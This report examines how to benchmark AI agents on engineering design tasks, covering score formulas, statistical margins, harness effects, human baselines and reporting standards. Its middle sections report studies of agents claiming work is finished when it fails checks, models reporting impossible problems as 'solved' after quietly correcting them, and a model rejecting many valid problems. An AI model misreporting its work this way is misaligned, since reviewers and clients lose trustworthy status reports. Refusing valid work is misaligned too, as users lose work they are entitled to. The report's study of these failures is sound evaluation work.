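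Reviewers also get tired and can easily miss a wrong number in a tidy table. A program should therefore check the arithmetic first, which leaves the engineer more time for judgments that a program cannot make.

### Combining safety and cost in one score

A plain rubric cannot distinguish a good design from one that is barely acceptable. *PLE* gives the example of two cable schedules that pass every code check, although one costs over 20% more to install. Most of the tasks that agents helped to build therefore use this formula:

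s = 0.4p + 0.6GO′

- s is the score, from 0 to 1.
- p is the fraction of all constraints that the design meets. These include hard constraints, on safety and feasibility, and soft ones, on documentation and conventions.
- G is 1 if the design meets every hard constraint and 0 if it fails any of them.
- O′ is the objective score, which measures how good the design is on a scale from 0 to 1.

When the goal is the cheapest compliant design, the grader first calculates O, a lower bound on the cost divided by the design's actual cost. No compliant design can cost less than the lower bound. The grader then compares O with O_naive, the same ratio for a compliant design that nobody has tried to optimise:

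O′ = (O − O_naive) ÷ (1 − O_naive), with anything below 0 counted as 0

Suppose design A meets 18 of 20 constraints but fails a hard one. Then p is 0.90 and G is 0, so A scores 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.36, whatever it costs.

Design B meets 19 constraints, including every hard one, and costs 120. The lower bound is 100 and the naive design costs 150, so O is 100 ÷ 120 ≈ 0.83 and O_naive is 100 ÷ 150 ≈ 0.67. O is halfway between O_naive and 1, so O′ = 0.5, and B scores 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.68. A plain rubric with equal weights would have given A 0.90 and B 0.95, making them look almost equally useful.

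The formula is a clear improvement, but it can still rank an unsafe design above a safe one. Suppose design C meets every hard constraint, misses three soft ones and costs 150, the same as the naive design. Its O′ is 0, so it scores 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.34, slightly less than A. An engineer could correct C's paperwork and build it, while A needs a redesign. Changing the weights would not help, because C's second term is 0 whatever its weight.

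Multiplying the whole score by G would fix this, since A would then get 0. Trashchenkov's power-engineering benchmark follows this rule, and *PLE* does something similar in a few tasks, such as giving zero to a layout of pipes and cables with a serious collision. But many weak models would then score close to zero, and researchers could no longer tell which were improving. A tester could avoid choosing between the two rules by publishing s together with the share of designs for which G is 1, and a buyer should look at that share first.

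The weights can also decide which of two safe designs scores higher. Design D meets all 20 constraints but costs 123, and it scores about 0.66 against B's 0.68. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, D would lead by 0.78 to 0.77. The choice of naive design matters even more. If that design cost 200 instead of 150, B's score would rise from 0.68 to 0.78 with no change to B. The formula also gives the cheapest compliant design the top score, although an engineer might sensibly choose a larger cable to allow for future load.

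### Why meeting 91% of the constraints is not enough

*PLE* grades each item in a deliverable separately, and one broken hard constraint makes an item unusable even if it meets all the others. On the agent-built tasks, Claude Opus 5.5's items met 91% of their constraints on average, but only 41.3% of the items met every hard constraint.

Suppose an item has ten hard constraints and the agent meets each one 91% of the time. If failures are independent, it meets all ten about 39% of the time (0.91¹⁰), or 43% if there are nine constraints. The result in *PLE* falls between these two figures, but the match is partly coincidence because the 91% includes soft constraints and real failures tend to occur together. For example, one misread drawing can break several constraints at once.

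For 90% of such items to pass all ten hard constraints, the agent would have to meet each constraint about 99% of the time. Even a 1% failure rate adds up in a large deliverable. If each of the 32 circuits in a schedule has a 1% chance of an undersized cable, more than a quarter of schedules will contain at least one.

Trying to save money probably makes this harder, because the cheapest compliant designs tend to be close to a limit. There is some evidence from chip design, where more than a third of the attempts in *AIChipBench* to speed up a correct design ended without a correct one.

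Averaging can hide these failures. *PLE* scores a task by averaging s over the items in its deliverable. If four items score 0.90 and a fifth fails a hard constraint and scores 0.36, the task still scores 0.79. The firm should count any cable schedule with an unsafe circuit as failed, and record the number of unsafe circuits separately.

### Wrong work that the agent reports as finished

An undersized cable in a neat schedule is more dangerous than a missing file because it is less obvious, especially if the agent says it has checked everything. Rodrigues and colleagues use the term "silent failure" for a valid-looking part that fails at least one check even though the agent reported it as done.

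Four models attempted each of 13 tasks three times, for 156 attempts in all. When the models wrote their code once and stopped, they claimed to have finished in 98% of attempts, but only 64% of those claims were correct. Silent failures made up 14.1% of all attempts. In the other false claims, the code had not produced a valid solid, which a user would soon notice.

The researchers then gave the models measurements of each part and refused to accept a claim until the model had seen the measurements of its final version. Silent failures fell to 3.2%, and 96% of the claims were correct. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the refusal rule. With the same measurements but without the rule, there were 14 silent failures in 156 attempts, compared with 5 when the rule was in place.

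A model's stated confidence can be almost useless. DeepSeek V3.2's confidence averaged 0.99 when it wrote its code in one go, but only 36% of its parts were right. None of the four models is among today's strongest, so better models may well have lower failure rates.

### Problems that have no answer

Yang and Wang tested a related failure in late September 2026. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each made up of a solvable problem and a copy made impossible by changing one value or assumption. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push up but not pull down. The beam's left end is calculated to lift by 3.49 mm, but in the impossible version a gauge shows it moving down by 2.84 mm.

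Fourteen models received the problems without warning that some might be faulty. Each reply had to end with a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". The researchers counted an impossible problem as rejected if the model chose "cannot solve" or withheld an answer.

| Model | Impossible problems rejected, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 each |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 |
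| Claude Fable 5.1 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 |

Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 together answered 12 of their 90 impossible problems incorrectly, although they detected the flaw in all 12. In 11 of the 12, the model pointed out the contradiction and solved a corrected version of the problem, but still reported the original as "solved". In five of those 11, the model mentioned the correction only in the text of the reply, outside the structured answer that another program would read.

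Solving a corrected problem can be acceptable engineering. Eight of the 12 misses concerned the beam and its gauge, where an engineer might reasonably suspect a faulty gauge and continue without it, but would normally tell the client. Someone who reads the whole reply sees that warning, but software that reads only the status treats the original problem as solved.

Models that solved more valid problems were not reliably better at rejecting impossible ones. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of a separate set of 25 valid problems and rejected 28 of the 30 impossible ones. Opus 4.8 solved 19 of the valid problems but rejected only 7 of the impossible ones.

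The wording of the form had a large effect. In a later test of four Claude models, the researchers replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Opus 5 then rejected all 30 flawed problems, up from 12, and Opus 4.8 also rejected all 30, up from 9. However, three of the models solved fewer valid problems, with Sonnet 5.5 falling from 29 to 25. The baseline was also unstable, since Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in earlier runs with the original form.

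The study used short text problems and gave the models no tools, so the rates may not apply to agents working in a project folder. Language models, not engineers, judged whether each reply had mentioned the flaw.

### Grading what the agent says about its work

These studies suggest that a tester should grade the deliverable and the agent's report separately, and then look at the combination.

| Task and deliverable | What the agent reports | Grade |
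|---|---|---|
| Possible task, correct work | Finished | Success |
| Possible task, correct work | Can't be done, or may be wrong | False alarm |
| Possible task, wrong work | Admits that a requirement is not met | Failure with a warning |
| Possible task, wrong work | Finished | Silent failure |
| Impossible task, no final design | Names the conflict and asks for a decision | Success |
| Impossible task, design for a corrected version | States the correction but reports the job as finished | Misleading status, with a warning in the text |
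| Impossible task, design that ignores the conflict | Finished | Silent failure |

A tester needs both possible and impossible tasks to fill in this table, because an agent that rejects everything would score perfectly on impossible tasks alone. The open model gpt-oss-120b came close to this, rejecting 14 of the possible problems and 10 of the impossible ones because the calculations were hard to do by hand. If each pair of possible and impossible versions counts as a success only when the agent gets both right, an agent can't gain by rejecting everything.

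The firm can make such pairs from its own work. Suppose a client has already bought 6 mm² cable for the 26 A shower and wants the voltage drop kept within 5%, or 11.5 V. The cable complies at 40 m, where the drop is about 7.6 V, but at 70 m the drop is about 13.3 V and no schedule can satisfy the client's request. The agent should then say so and ask whether to use a larger cable.

Validation claims such as "checked to BS 7671" need their own grade. In their photonics tests, Momeni and colleagues classify a validation claim as overstated if the agent's checks were not independent or broad enough to support it. For example, running the same formula twice is not an independent check, and an agent that checked only the current cannot claim to have checked voltage drop. The grader should compare each claim with the agent's files and command log, and mark it unsupported if there is no matching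 check.

The firm should also add a field to its schedule template where the agent can report that the project documents conflict, and make sure the reviewing engineer sees it first. The firm should test the new template on ordinary circuits as well as on the tasks with conflicting documents, because a similar change made some models worse at valid problems.

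## Running the models and reading the scores

The British firm now has 40 tasks and a way to grade them, so it can start running models. Each score will depend partly on the setup. It will also depend partly on luck, because the tasks are only a sample of the firm's jobs and a model can do the same job well once and badly the next time.

### What to settle before the first run

A tester who adjusts the setup after seeing results can easily end up with one that favours a particular model. The table lists what to settle in advance, with Google's choices for *PLE* and possible choices for the firm. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how long a model works on a problem before answering.

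| Setting | *PLE* | The British firm |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact model names | Exact model name, with any fallback model recorded |
| Harness | Seven public harnesses, plus Grok Build for Grok 4.7, all with version numbers | The vendor's own product |
| Tools | Documents, spreadsheets, PDFs, mail and code, without internet access | The same, plus one version of the firm's cable-sizing software |
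| Reasoning effort | The highest setting each model has | The setting the vendor would sell |
| Time and cost limits | Six hours per run | Two hours and $50 per run |
| Attempts | Three runs of each task | Three runs of each task |
| Human help | None | None before the engineer's review |

A model's name doesn't always show which model answered, because a service may pass some requests to a weaker fallback model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers couldn't readily tell whether Anthropic's newest model or a lesser one was answering under the name Fable 5. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page of independent test results, labels Fable 5.2 with its reasoning effort and fallback setting.

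Tool versions matter because agents write commands for specific programs. In *Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents take a small processor core from code to a physical layout with commercial chip-design software. Many of the physical-design failures came from mismatched commands, especially those that depend on the software's version or how it is running. An agent could therefore fail after a routine software update without the model getting any worse.

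A tight time limit can change what a test measures. In Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 97 minutes on the *PLE* tasks that agents helped to build, so a one-hour limit would probably have cut off many of its attempts. The actual six-hour limit had little effect. Across all models, only about 1% of runs scored zero because they ran out of time or the agent's software failed.

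A limit set in dollars should be reported with the prices charged, because the same work can cost more at a faster speed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, describes a fast mode at twice the normal price for input. Recording the number of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) lets others recalculate the cost later.

The tester also needs a rule for failed runs. Google repeated runs that failed for outside reasons, such as a provider error before the model's first reply, and gave zero to runs that ended without a gradable deliverable. Removing all 11 of Opus 5.5's zero scores in Claude Code would raise its average from 50.6% to 52.9%, an increase as large as its lead over second-placed GPT-6 Astra.

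Human help is harder to control when a task requires the agent to ask a question, and one or two of the firm's tasks with conflicting documents might require this. The firm can write the client's replies before the test and give every agent the same reply to the same question. If anyone gives a further hint, the firm should record it and count that run separately.

The harness should save the settings automatically, because people misremember them. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the system card that describes Claude Fable 5's abilities and risks (Anthropic, 2026). The card had described a grading change for BenchCAD that was not yet in place for the runs that produced the published scores.

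### How far the setup can move a score

BenchCAD, which tests how well models build mechanical parts in code, illustrates how much the harness matters. *BenchCAD*, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, describes the first version, which has 17,900 parts in 106 families, such as wing nuts. About half of the families follow dimensions from published industrial standards. In the main task, a model sees four views of a part and writes a program in CadQuery, a Python library for modelling solids. The grader runs the program and divides the volume where the new solid and the original overlap by the total volume they occupy together, so a perfect copy scores 1. In other tasks, the model answers numerical questions about parts or edits an existing program.

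The first version of BenchCAD gave models no tools. BenchCAD's July 2026 plan described version 2.0 as a test of agents that use tools, see what their programs produce and revise them over several turns. According to Stevenson (2026), in *BenchCAD’s Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future*, version 2.1 has a core test of 100 cases, including rebuilding assemblies from engineering drawings and wiring circuit boards.

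Claude Fable 5.2 scored 0.754 on this test in BenchCAD's standard harness and 0.835 with tools in Claude Code, which EconoTimes reported as 83.5%. Fable 5.1 scored 0.444 in Claude Code, so changing the model affected the score far more than changing the harness did. But the eight-point gap between harnesses could easily reverse the order of two closely matched models, and Stevenson reports that BenchCAD does not consider scores from different harnesses comparable. BenchCAD also says that versions 2.0 and 2.1 are not directly comparable, so Fable 5.2's 0.835 cannot be compared with the 0.875 that OpenAI reported on version 2.0.

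Which score to use depends on the claim. A customer who plans to use Fable 5.2 in Claude Code would learn more from the 0.835 score, while someone ranking models from several companies needs scores from the same harness.

The effect can be far larger outside engineering. On the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum reasoning effort, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In an OpenAI harness that kept the model's reasoning between requests and shortened long conversations, it scored 99.9% at a lower effort and 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none. An engineering agent that works through dozens of files may also depend on how well its harness preserves earlier work.

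*PLE* has the most complete engineering data on this question, because Google ran 12 of the 14 models in the same seven harnesses. The gap between a model's best and worst harness ranged from 0.7 to 12.1 percentage points, with a median of 3.0. Llama 4 Maverick had the smallest gap, but it never scored above 0.7%, so its scores had almost no room to vary. Gemini 4 Argon had the largest, scoring 43.2% in Claude Code and 31.1% in OpenHands. OpenHands was the second-best harness for Opus 5.5, so a harness that suits one strong model may not suit another.

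Ranking models by their best harness score also favours models that ran in more harnesses. Opus 5.5's 50.6% is the best of seven results, while GPT-6 Astra ran only in OpenAI's Codex, where it scored 48.3%. Opus 5.5 scored 49.3% in Codex, so comparing the two models there reduces its lead from 2.3 points to 1.0. Codex may favour OpenAI's model, so neither comparison is perfectly fair.

The setup can change the cost much more than the score. Opus 5.5 cost $35.15 per task in Codex and $17.18 in Claude Code, where it scored slightly better. Deng and colleagues compared three agent designs and four models using a measure that relates design quality to running time and cost. Agents that made similar progress on the chip differed on this measure by a factor of up to 141.

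### How precise a single score is

GPT-6 Astra's score of 69.3% on EEBench came with a margin of plus or minus 10. A margin like this often marks a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would contain the true value in 95% of repeated tests. Here the true value is the model's average over all the tasks that the sample represents. If a model passes a share p of n independent pass-or-fail tasks, then approximately

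margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For p = 0.693, a margin of 10 points would require about 82 tasks. EEBench has 13, for which the formula gives a margin of about 25 points, so its figure must mean something else. The developers may have used the spread of the task scores, which include partial credit. The standard deviation measures how far scores typically fall from their average, and a standard deviation of about 18 points over 13 tasks would give a 95% margin of 10 points.

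The figure could also be one standard error, in which case the 95% margin is nearly 20 points. Or it could come from repeated runs. Six runs of each task would produce 78 results, close to the 82 in the formula, but they would still cover only 13 circuits. A reader would need to ask the developers which of these the figure is before using it to compare models.

The next table applies the formula to several benchmarks, assuming every task is pass-or-fail and the model passed half. Partial credit usually makes the real margins smaller, and the formula is only approximate for the shortest tests.

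| Benchmark | Tasks | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| EEBench | 13 | 27 |
| *CAD-bench* | 17 | 24 |
| *EDA Bench* | 35 | 17 |
| *PLE* | 85 | 11 |
| BenchCAD 2.1, core test | 100 | 10 |

Halving a score's margin of error takes four times as many tasks. Many engineering benchmarks therefore have enough tasks to tell a good model from a poor one, but too few to tell two good models apart.

The firm's own result needs more care because it weighted the five kinds of job. The model in the earlier example passed 8, 6, 4, 5 and 2 of the eight tasks in each kind, for a weighted pass rate of about 81%. For a stratified sample,

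margin = 1.96 × √(sum over all kinds of share² × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where n is 8 for each kind. This gives a margin of about 8 points, which is too optimistic. The model passed all eight ordinary circuits, so the formula treats its success on them as certain and adds nothing for 55% of the firm's work. But eight successes out of eight support only a 95% lower bound of 0.05^(1/8), or about 69%. If that were the true rate on ordinary circuits, the weighted rate would be about 64% instead of 81%.

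The firm can fix this cheaply, since ordinary circuits cost about $1,000 each to prepare. Adding 16 more, with no failures, would raise the lower bound to 88%. This is probably a better use of $16,000 than preparing three or four more tasks with conflicting documents, at least for estimating how many schedules will pass review.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Most buyers want to know which of two models is better. A tester should give both models the same tasks and calculate the difference between their scores on each task, which statisticians call a paired comparison. Some tasks are hard for every model, and pairing stops this shared difficulty from adding to the uncertainty in the comparison.

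Suppose each model's scores have a standard deviation of 32 points across tasks. If each took a separate random set of 85 tasks, the 95% margin on the difference between their averages would be about 9.6 points. Now suppose they take the same 85 tasks, and the differences have a standard deviation of 25 points. The margin is then

1.96 × 25 ÷ √85 ≈ 5.3 points

Both standard deviations are assumptions, but plausible ones for a test with scores as spread out as those in *PLE*. With this margin, Opus 5.5's 2.3-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is consistent with anything from a 3.0-point lead for Astra to a 7.6-point lead for Opus. The benchmark would need about 450 tasks to reduce the margin to 2.3 points. So *PLE* has not settled which model is better at this kind of engineering, and a buyer could reasonably choose Astra because it costs about half as much.

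Tasks that share documents, like the 44 engineer-written ones in *PLE* with their 12 project folders, make the margin wider. A common approximation divides the number of tasks by

1 + (tasks per folder − 1) × correlation

The correlation measures how similar results are within a folder. If it is 0.3 for the differences between two models, the divisor is about 1.8, and the 44 tasks carry as much information as 24 independent ones. Applying this correction to the whole benchmark raises the margin from 5.3 to about 6.3 points. Testers can avoid the approximation by resampling whole folders instead of single tasks when they calculate the interval.

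For pass-or-fail results, only the tasks on which two models disagree help show which is better. Suppose one model passes 30 of the firm's 40 tasks, another passes 25, and they disagree on nine. The first model passes seven of those nine and the second passes the other two. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 18% of the time. This evidence doesn't justify paying much more for the first model, unless the second one's failures are more dangerous.

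### Why repeated runs can't replace more tasks

Running a model again is much cheaper than writing a new task. At $17.18 per attempt, three runs of Opus 5.5 on all 85 tasks in *PLE* cost about $4,400, less than Google paid engineers, on average, to write one task. Repeated runs are therefore a tempting way to make a result look precise.

Repeated runs help when measuring performance on a single task, because one run is weak evidence of how well a model does that task. When Google ran Opus 5.5 three times on the same task in the same harness, its best and worst scores differed by 15.4 points on average. The difference was at least 30 points in 105 of the 595 combinations of task and harness.

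The average over all 85 tasks was much steadier. Opus 5.5's three runs in Claude Code averaged 52.0%, 49.3% and 50.6%, and the standard deviation across three runs was between 0.3 and 1.8 points in every harness. But these figures show only how much the score varies when the same tasks are repeated. It could vary more with a new set of 85 tasks, because the mix of tasks that are easy or hard for the model would be different.

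Some arithmetic separates the two sources of uncertainty. An average range of 15.4 points over three runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 9 points between runs. If both models vary this much, and the 25-point standard deviation in the paired comparison describes averages of three runs, other designs would give these margins:

| Tasks | Runs of each task | Total runs per model | 95% margin on the difference, in points |
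|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1 | 85 | 5.8 |
| 85 | 3 | 255 | 5.3 |
| 85 | 100 | 8,500 | 5.1 |
| 255 | 1 | 255 | 3.3 |

Increasing the runs per task from three to a hundred would barely narrow the margin of error, but tripling the number of tasks would narrow it considerably, with no more runs than Google made. A firm that can afford only a few dozen tasks should still run each one about three times, mainly to find out how consistent the model is.

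### Success on average and success every time

Two models with the same average score can be very different to work with. If one model has a 70% chance of passing each task on any run, it will pass a given task three times in a row only 0.7³ ≈ 34% of the time. If another always passes 70% of the tasks and always fails the rest, it will pass 70% of them three times in a row. An engineer would usually prefer the second model, because once they know which jobs it fails, they can do those jobs themselves.

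Real models fall between these extremes. On the problem templates by Gull and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b averaged 0.81. If every variant had an equal and independent chance of success, the model would solve all 15 variants for only about 4% of the templates. It did so for 31%, so its failures were concentrated in particular templates.

A software test shows how to work out these figures from a short report. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs (92%) on 21 web-programming tasks, and solved 20 of the tasks (95%) at least once. Each task was run three times, so the unsolved task accounts for three of the five failures. The other two fell on one or two tasks, so the model solved either 18 or 19 tasks every time (86% or 90%). The same results could therefore support a headline score of 95%, 92%, or a figure that may be as low as 86%.

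The 95% matters only if someone can pick out the successful run. A programmer may be able to do that with automatic tests, but the firm would have to pay an engineer to check several cable schedules for each job. The firm should report the average to set its budget, and the share of tasks passed on every run to decide how closely to review the work.

### Setting a human baseline

A human baseline is the score of qualified people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Without one, a reader may assume that engineers would score close to 100%, which is often wrong on a strict test.

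CAD-Bench Lab's *A research-grade benchmark for AI CAD agents* (2026), which is separate from the 17-task *CAD-bench*, reports a baseline from four senior mechanical engineers. The engineers averaged 86.4 on a combined score for geometry, engineering, manufacturability and reasoning (95% interval 84.5 to 88.8), yet they passed only 39% of tasks on the first attempt. The second-placed entry, a commercial text-to-CAD tool, scored 71.9 and passed 4%. A model that passed 35% would be far below a perfect score but only four percentage points below the engineers.

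This baseline is useful, but it covers only a pilot of 28 tasks from May 2026, and four people are too few to represent mechanical engineers in general. According to the benchmark's description of its method, four mechanical engineers wrote the reference parts. If they were the same four, they had an advantage that the agents lacked.

Human baselines seem rare in engineering. *PLE* reports results for 14 models but no engineers, and the leaderboards for BenchCAD's first version also list only models. In many benchmarks, the closest substitute is a reference design, which does not show how many competent engineers would match it in an afternoon.

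For the cable test, a qualified person should be someone who regularly sizes cables to BS 7671 and had no part in writing the tasks. A senior engineer who moved into management ten years ago may do worse than a junior designer who does this work every week. The firm should choose the engineers before seeing their results, and record their experience.

The engineers should get the same project folders, request, software and internet access as the agents, and the same prepared answers to questions. Equal time is harder to define, because an agent can compare dozens of files in minutes, while a person can often ignore most of them at a glance. The firm could give both groups a two-hour limit and publish the time and cost each used. Quilter's *A data driven look at PCB layout efficiency in 2026* suggests measuring input preparation, active engineering, automatic computation and calendar time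 separately. A single total might not show that a fast automatic run also needed an hour of an engineer's clean-up.

The grading should be blind, as for the agents, but graders will still be able to tell who produced some schedules, perhaps from a model's long explanations. They can record a guess for each schedule, and if they are usually right, the firm should rely more on checks a program can make.

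A basic baseline need not cost much more than the $8,000 the firm already plans to spend on a second engineer's check of the reference answers. The firm could divide this work at random among three engineers, giving each some of every kind of job, and grade their schedules the same way as the agents'. The baseline would then not depend on one person's good or bad week. If an engineer disagrees with a reference answer, someone who doesn't know which answer is which should choose between them. Otherwise, the engineers may get credit for changing the answer key in their own favour. Having all three engineers do all 40 tasks would cost $24,000, but it would also show how often competent people disagree.

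A test also needs a low reference point, because a model can earn marks without doing the work. On BenchCAD's questions about pictures of parts, a test with blank images scored 0.375. The best model in Zhang and colleagues' results scored 0.587, only 0.212 higher. The firm could set its own low reference point by scoring a schedule that gives every circuit the most common cable size.

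## What a standard benchmark would have to record

Other firms can use the British firm's results only if they know how it got them. An evaluation record is a structured account of what the tester ran, under which conditions, who graded the output and what score it received. With a standard benchmark, every tester would record the same details in the same structure, which is far from what published tests do now.

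### How little testers disclose now

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two scores on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified that differed by about ten points for nominally the same model. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still couldn't tell which score to cite. The two teams had used different harnesses, and the official harness's version label had since changed.

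A May 2026 audit examined the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks test agents, and the other four are older sets of coding, mathematics and knowledge questions. Each paper received 1 for each reporting field it disclosed, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none.

| Field | What full disclosure involves | Mean, 8 agent papers | Mean, 4 older papers |
|---|---|---|---|
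| Benchmark identity | Version, tasks used, grader version | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Software, prompt, tools, stopping rule, exact environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | Model, sampling method, attempts per task | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, money or time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Categories with counts, linked to tasks | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| **All applicable fields** | | **0.38** | **0.66** |

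None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models or identified its software environment by a digest. A digest is a code calculated from the contents of a packaged environment, so it changes if anything inside changes. Several papers gave only a name and label, which someone could later attach to a different package.

The agent papers did worse than the other group mainly on cost, benchmark identity and failures. The harness field, which applies only to agents, does not explain the gap, because without it the agent papers' average would be slightly lower, about 0.36.

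One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and several scores were borderline. Some of the papers are old (the SWE-bench paper tested GPT-4 and Claude 2), so newer papers may disclose more. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found many omissions but no false statements, which suggests that most authors had never been asked for these details.

AI companies' own reports have similar gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology.

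Of 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report on at least one test, and another eight were partly met. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing in full how the testers prompted and equipped the model, and saying what result would have changed the company's conclusion. Omissions also varied by company. For a virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

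The virology test shows why a benchmark would have to record its answer format. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer. When the test's developer asked for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format did not show o3's nine-point lead, although the two versions also had slightly different questions.

### Every Eval Ever, a shared format for results

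Researchers have begun to standardise records of language-model tests in general. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a data format and a public repository of results. Each test run becomes one file with up to five blocks of information.

| Block | Required | Examples of optional fields |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Organisation, type of source, tester's relationship to the model's developer | Source name and web address |
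| Model | Name and standard identifier | Developer, service or software that ran the model |
| Settings | Nothing | Temperature (how random the output is), output limit, tools |
| Results | Test, dataset, score, whether lower is better | Unit, possible range, uncertainty |
| Individual answers | Nothing | Prompts, outputs, tool calls, token counts, errors |

Each file must also name the software that ran the test and its version, though a contributor can write "unknown". These light requirements let the repository accept results from papers, leaderboards and test logs. By May 2026 it had more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

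But contributors leave most optional fields empty. The repository's results came in 31 formats. On average across these formats, only 23% of results gave a temperature and 27% named the service that ran the model.

When published scores conflict, the Every Eval Ever format keeps them all and records the harness, the software that runs the test, beside each one, so readers can see why they differ. For example, published scores for the model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, include 63.7 and 48.8 because the evaluations used different harnesses.

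Two programs can give the same model different scores because they use different units. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.47 in one program and 8.79 in another. The total error was identical, but one program divided it by the number of tokens and the other by the number of words.

In the other case, a software update changed the test questions. Batzner and colleagues reran an older test that draws 1,000 pairs of products from a dataset. They used the same files, instructions and random seed (the number that fixes a random draw), but none of their 1,000 examples matched the originals. A newer version of pandas, a common data-handling program, had put the rows in a different order. The examples still had the same row numbers, so anyone who matched them by number would have compared answers to different questions.

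Individual answers can also explain a suspicious score. One model's official result on a reasoning test included empty answers, all marked zero. The model had begun each of these answers with a line break, which the test software treated as a signal to stop. This would have looked like a lack of reasoning ability in a table of final scores.

### What Evaluation Cards add for a reader

A repository file is hard for a buyer to read. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, combine the data from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of benchmarks and models, then display four signals with the results:

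- **Reproducibility** warns the reader if basic settings are missing. These are temperature and output limit, plus the agent's plan and limits in tests of agents.
- **Completeness** is the share of 28 descriptive fields that are filled in for the benchmark.
- **Provenance** shows who reported the score and whether they also developed the model.
- **Comparability** warns the reader if scores for the same model and test differ by more than five points between setups or organisations.

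Each score also has a path showing what it measures. "GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH" could refer to several sets of problems, so the card lists the collection that reported the score, the version of the test, the topic and the measure. On an engineering card, the path could lead from an overall score to electrical tasks, then to cable sizing, then to the share of schedules that meet every safety requirement.

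Readers can choose a detailed or a plain-language view. If settings are missing, the detailed view lists which ones, and the plain-language view displays a note that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model.

Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 102,000 results. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so readers usually had nothing to check it against. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than the threshold. GPT-5's scores on one mathematics test ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

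Some of these conflicts may not be real. The five-point threshold does not account for chance, which matters on short tests. The software that matches different names for the same benchmark was right for only 77.4% of a sample, so some of the conflicting scores could come from different tests.

The settings that the cards treat as basic also suit chat models better than engineering agents. *PLE* reports harness versions, reasoning effort and a time limit but no temperature or output limit, so a card would mark its results as hard to reproduce. For a long engineering job, the reasoning effort and time limit are probably more informative.

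### The extra fields engineering needs

Neither scheme has dedicated fields for the edition of a building code or the severity of a design fault. The list below is new, not a published standard, and draws mainly on problems in the tests described so far.

| Field | What to record | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Governing code or standard | Title, edition, amendments and jurisdiction | A correct answer under one edition can be wrong under another |
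| Units and tolerances | Units of every graded quantity, rounding and accepted error | A loose tolerance can pass a design that is over a limit |
| Solver and tool versions | Every program the agent or grader used, with a digest of the environment | An update can change the results or break the agent's commands |
| Simulation settings | Mesh, loads, supports, time step and convergence check | The same design can pass or fail depending on the settings |
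| Hard constraints | Each requirement, its source and why it is hard | One hard constraint can decide whether a design is usable |
| Input documents | Every file, with its revision, first public date and digest | A missing or outdated drawing changes the task |
| Deliverable format | File types, templates and required contents | A change of format can change the score, as in the virology test |
| Human interventions | Every hint, correction and edit, with the minutes spent | Unrecorded help makes an agent look more independent than it is |
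| Failures by severity | Counts of unsafe, repairable and cosmetic faults, and whether the agent gave a warning | An average gives no sign of how dangerous the failures are |
| Cost and time | Tokens, prices, running time and engineers' hours | A cheap run can be expensive to check |
| Reviewer qualifications | Discipline, licence, recent experience with the code, ties to the developer | A reviewer may not know the code or may have an interest in the result |

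The record would have to include the simulation settings, because they can change whether a design passes. To calculate the stress in a bracket, a simulator divides the part into small pieces called elements. Large elements can smooth out a local peak in the stress. Suppose the limit is 250 MPa, and the calculated peak is 235 MPa with 5 mm elements but 262 MPa with 1 mm elements. Two testers using these different element sizes would disagree about whether the same bracket passes. At a perfectly sharp inner corner, the calculated stress keeps rising as the elements shrink, so the tester also has to record where on the part the limit applies.

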